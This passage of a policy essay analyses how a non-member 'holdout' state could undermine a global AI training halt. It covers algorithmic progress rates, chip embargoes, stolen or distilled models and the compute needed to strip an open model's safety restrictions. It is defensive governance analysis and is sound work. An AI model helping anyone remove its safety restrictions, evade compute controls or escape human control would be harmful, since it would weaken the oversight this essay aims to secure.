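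Another way to measure progress is to hold compute fixed and see how much models improve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts many tests on a common scale, found gains of 0.1 to 1.6 units a year, with a median of about 0.4. Because the highest gain is sixteen times the lowest, any single date for when a holdout would catch up is unreliable.

Researchers also disagree about who benefits from better methods, which the estimates don't show. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that most of the measured gains between 2017 and 2023 could come from two changes that help more as training runs grow, the adoption of the transformer (the design behind today's language models) and a better balance between a model's size and the amount of data. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives a hypothetical example of a method that doubles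 efficiency at 10^15 FLOP and improves it a thousandfold at 10^25.

If future improvements follow this pattern, small clusters may gain much less than the table assumes. Tadepalli reports that gains that did not depend on scale totaled only about 2.6-fold from 2012 to 2023. At that pace, five years of progress would shorten the 16-year run on 1,000 chips to about ten years.

This helps an agreement, but only up to a point. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020 with about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, so a holdout that could train with 10^24 FLOP would already be at a scale where transformers are far better than earlier architectures. It would miss only the later improvements that need still larger runs, and nobody knows how many there will be.

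### Whether new methods reach the holdout

The historical rates of AI progress come from an industry that was growing very fast. Tadepalli estimates that research staff at the leading companies grew about 2.4-fold a year, and the companies bought more chips every year to test their ideas. One country working alone would have a tiny fraction of these researchers and chips. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models AI progress, measured by the length of tasks that AI can complete, as slowing in proportion to any slowdown in compute growth. If that is roughly right, a worldwide limit on training would also slow the discovery of better methods, including those a holdout might copy.

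An agreement that limited training but allowed open research would lose much of this benefit. Companies and universities would still publish their discoveries, and the holdout could use them without running the experiments. A few researchers who moved there could make a large difference, because few people can advance frontier AI. MIRI also worries that a member could secretly move its own forbidden research to a holdout. MIRI thinks a country with few chips would need many years to overcome the coalition's advantage through its own research. But a single discovery can save years of gradual progress. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of progress at the usual rate.

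A chip embargo would only partly limit a country outside an AI agreement. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that the compute a dollar buys has grown about 1.5-fold a year, or 7.6-fold over five years. A holdout cut off from new chips would lose that gain and the chance to buy more chips. It would still get the gain from better methods, which is 243-fold over five years at a threefold yearly rate, if those methods reached it.

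Members could keep lowering their compute limit as methods improved. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an expert panel lower it whenever a model reaches a given level of performance with less compute than before. But the lower limit would bind only members. The panel's findings would be useful mainly for warning members how much more a holdout could now do with its existing chips.

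AI that does AI research could change all these dates. Tadepalli asks whether progress could keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips and human researchers, which is roughly the position of a country under embargo. For that to happen, AI systems would have to take over research tasks fast enough that the work left to people didn't slow the rest. Each doubling of research effort would also have to more than double the work a chip could do on those tasks.

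Tadepalli estimates the return on efficiency by dividing the yearly logarithmic growth of efficiency by that of research staff, which gives 0.92 ÷ 0.86, or 1.07. Anything above 1 is enough for acceleration, but the range runs from 0.45 to 2.52. The estimate for taking over tasks is safer, at 3.45, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22. Both conditions held in 49% of the simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of such an acceleration, because the inputs are too uncertain and describe past progress.

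In this model, the number of chips affects how soon progress accelerates, but not whether it does. A small country could therefore meet the conditions for acceleration, just as a large one could. But the model leaves out the chips needed for training and experiments, and those are the chips a holdout would most lack.

### Copied, stolen and openly released models

A holdout could skip most of the training by obtaining a finished model. Barnett points out that a model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train and only a few to run. The weights of the largest openly released models, which are the numbers that training produces, take up about a terabyte and fit on one portable hard drive. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so thirteen could hold such a model, and sixteen would leave some memory for running it. A cluster that small could go unmonitored even in a member state.

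A holdout could start from a capable model that is already public. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models trained above 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, many of them openly released. They accept that nobody can stop people from using the released models, so their draft agreement only limits further training. It allows members up to 10^23 FLOP, which would be enough to remove a model's safety restrictions or teach it specialised skills. A holdout would ignore that limit, and with 1,000 chips it could do that much training in about 28 hours.

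A holdout would gain more by stealing an unreleased model. The thieves would need access to a developer's network only once, and the developer might not notice. North Korea's hackers have broken into well-defended companies to steal cryptocurrency, though copying a terabyte of data unnoticed is a different task. A holdout could also train its own model on the answers of a better one, which is called distillation. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had done this with OpenAI's models. Members could make distillation harder by checking who their customers are and limiting how much each can ask, but any useful public service would still provide some answers that a holdout could train on.

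Members could not recover these copies, just as they could not recover the ones a departing state keeps. Barnett writes that ordinary training already leaves many copies across many chips. He rates the release of a dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse, whereas members could recover from other failures, such as a refusal to admit inspectors, if politics changed.

The members therefore largely determine how dangerous a weak holdout can be. If their companies stop releasing more powerful models and guard the ones they have, a country with 1,000 chips has only old models and whatever it can slowly train itself. But if a member releases a model that can do AI research, the chip calculation in the table hardly matters, because the holdout would start with a frontier model.

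### What North Korea and Iran have

Neither North Korea nor Iran publishes a count of its AI chips, and outsiders know little about their computing. Iran's best-known supercomputer, Simorgh, opened at Amirkabir University in Tehran in 2021, rated at 0.56 × 10^15 operations a second. A single H100 chip is faster than that in AI training, though supercomputers are rated on more precise arithmetic, at which AI chips are much slower. By either measure, Simorgh could not have trained a frontier model. But Iran has a large number of well-trained engineers, and many of them could work with open models.

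North Korean scientists have published papers on machine learning. In February 2024 Microsoft and OpenAI reported that the country's hackers were using language models to research targets and draft deceptive emails. The hackers needed internet access and false identities to do this, but no chips of their own.

North Korea has the money to buy more chips than a holdout would need. The $1.5 billion that its hackers took from Bybit would have bought about 48,000 H100s at the 2025 price, if anyone had been willing to sell them. Black-market sellers would charge more, but a holdout would need only 1,000, under 1% of the middle estimate of the chips smuggled into China in 2024. Nobody has shown publicly that North Korea has made such a purchase. It would also need reliable electricity, spare parts and people who have run large clusters, and failures become more frequent as a cluster grows.

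Neither North Korea nor Iran looks likely to train a frontier model of its own within a few years. They could adapt open models for hacking or weapons research, and a stolen model would help them much more. A rich country with large data centres would be a much more capable holdout. The United Arab Emirates agreed in 2025 to host a one-gigawatt data centre for OpenAI. A site of that size could hold more than 700,000 H100s, given their estimated power use. If such a country took control of the chips on its territory and left the agreement, it would start beyond the last row of the table.

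### MIRI's demand that everyone stop

Scher and colleagues write that a halt "must extend to all countries". MIRI's later post says that "partial adoption is not a deal-breaker". These statements are compatible because MIRI wants all dangerous development to stop but does not need every government to sign. It could tolerate a non-member that had few chips and trained nothing forbidden. If that country tried to build superintelligence, members would respond with sanctions, sabotage and eventually force. MIRI considers it vital that every country with many advanced chips joins.

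Barnett is similarly cautious, and thinks members might be able to use diplomacy, economic pressure or military threats to cope with a few states that refuse to comply. The number of untracked chips matters more than their share of the world's total. Roughly 20 million AI chips have been made so far, so even if members monitored 99% of them, the other 200,000 would be enough to match the largest training run of 2025 in about a month.

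MIRI is right to insist on this if an uncontrolled system anywhere could threaten everyone, and if a holdout could build one before members had learned how to control AI. In that case, a strong economy or army would not protect the members. But a rule that members will always stop a forbidden project would be hard to enforce. It would be least credible against a country as hard to attack as North Korea, so members would have to rely on preventing it from getting chips and models.

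### Finke's agreement with states outside it

Finke imagines an AI agreement among the NATO countries and China that some weaker states do not join. This case is deliberately pessimistic, because Finke expects members to press everyone to join and thinks they would probably succeed. The agreement's limit on training would not stop progress, because better methods and data would keep improving the members' models. If a holdout still came close to catching up, members could use the four-month withdrawal clause and develop faster.

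Finke also points to Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which lets a state withdraw from a treaty in rare cases after a fundamental change of circumstances. Finke thinks the article would likely apply if a non-member gained a realistic chance to overtake the members. However, it covers only changes the parties did not foresee. If the drafters had discussed holdouts at length, members could hardly claim that they had not foreseen one, so they would be safer with an explicit withdrawal clause.

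Members that had kept their chips could catch up quickly. A member with 100,000 chips and knowledge of the same methods could repeat in one day a training run that took the holdout's 1,000 chips a hundred days. This makes Finke's plan reasonable if members mainly fear that a rival will overtake them. The plan does not help if they fear an AI system that nobody can control, because members that left the agreement to stay ahead would be racing to build such a system themselves. The holdout's project would then have ended the agreement without finishing a model.

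The plan also requires members to detect the holdout's progress early. They might not have long, since a holdout with 10,000 chips could match the 2025 frontier within about two years at Tadepalli's rate.

### Keeping a lead or building defences

Some people would rather not limit the leading countries at all, because they think the best protection against a reckless or hostile country is for more careful ones to have better AI. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) discuss a version of this strategy in which the US government runs a national project and uses its advantage to control AI development worldwide. They rate the risks of losing control of AI, of war and of a lasting authoritarian regime as high under this plan, and only the risk of misuse by others as low. They rate a worldwide halt as low risk on everything except authoritarianism, which they rate as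 medium. Both work at MIRI, which advocates a halt, and the ratings are their own judgements.

A lead can still be useful to supporters of a halt. Barnett and Scher think the United States could pause alone for a short time if it were far enough ahead, and use the time to negotiate. Finke estimates that the United States leads China by about seven months. The lead over a country with 1,000 chips would be several years on most of the estimates in the table. The members of an agreement would therefore have time to wait for a weak holdout to join, but the United States could not wait for China.

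Other people would concentrate on defence, such as better software security, faster vaccines and early detection of new diseases. This approach, often called defensive acceleration, doesn't need the holdout's consent. It suits cyberattacks fairly well, because members with better models could find and fix flaws in their own software first. Scher and colleagues accept that defenders may eventually win against cyberattacks, but expect a dangerous period before they have secured everything. They are more pessimistic about biological weapons, since releasing a virus could be much cheaper than protecting billions of people from it. A superintelligence might also invent weapons for which nobody had prepared a defence.

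Defence is a good answer to a holdout that has copied an older model and wants to misuse it, because members of the agreement could test the same model and prepare for what it can do. They could not prepare this way for a system more capable than any they had studied, whether or not its makers controlled it.

A holdout is also a bigger problem for an agreement meant to last longer. If methods improved 2.5-fold a year, a holdout with 1,000 chips could match the 2025 frontier shortly before Finke's five-year agreement ended, but members would have better models by then. MIRI wants a halt that could last for decades. Even if its research restrictions slowed the improvement to 1.5-fold a year, after twenty years the holdout could spend a hundred days training on the same 1,000 chips and match a run nearly sixty times larger than the largest of 2025. Over that time, members would have to bring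 the holdout into the agreement, take its chips away or make AI safe enough that its project no longer mattered.
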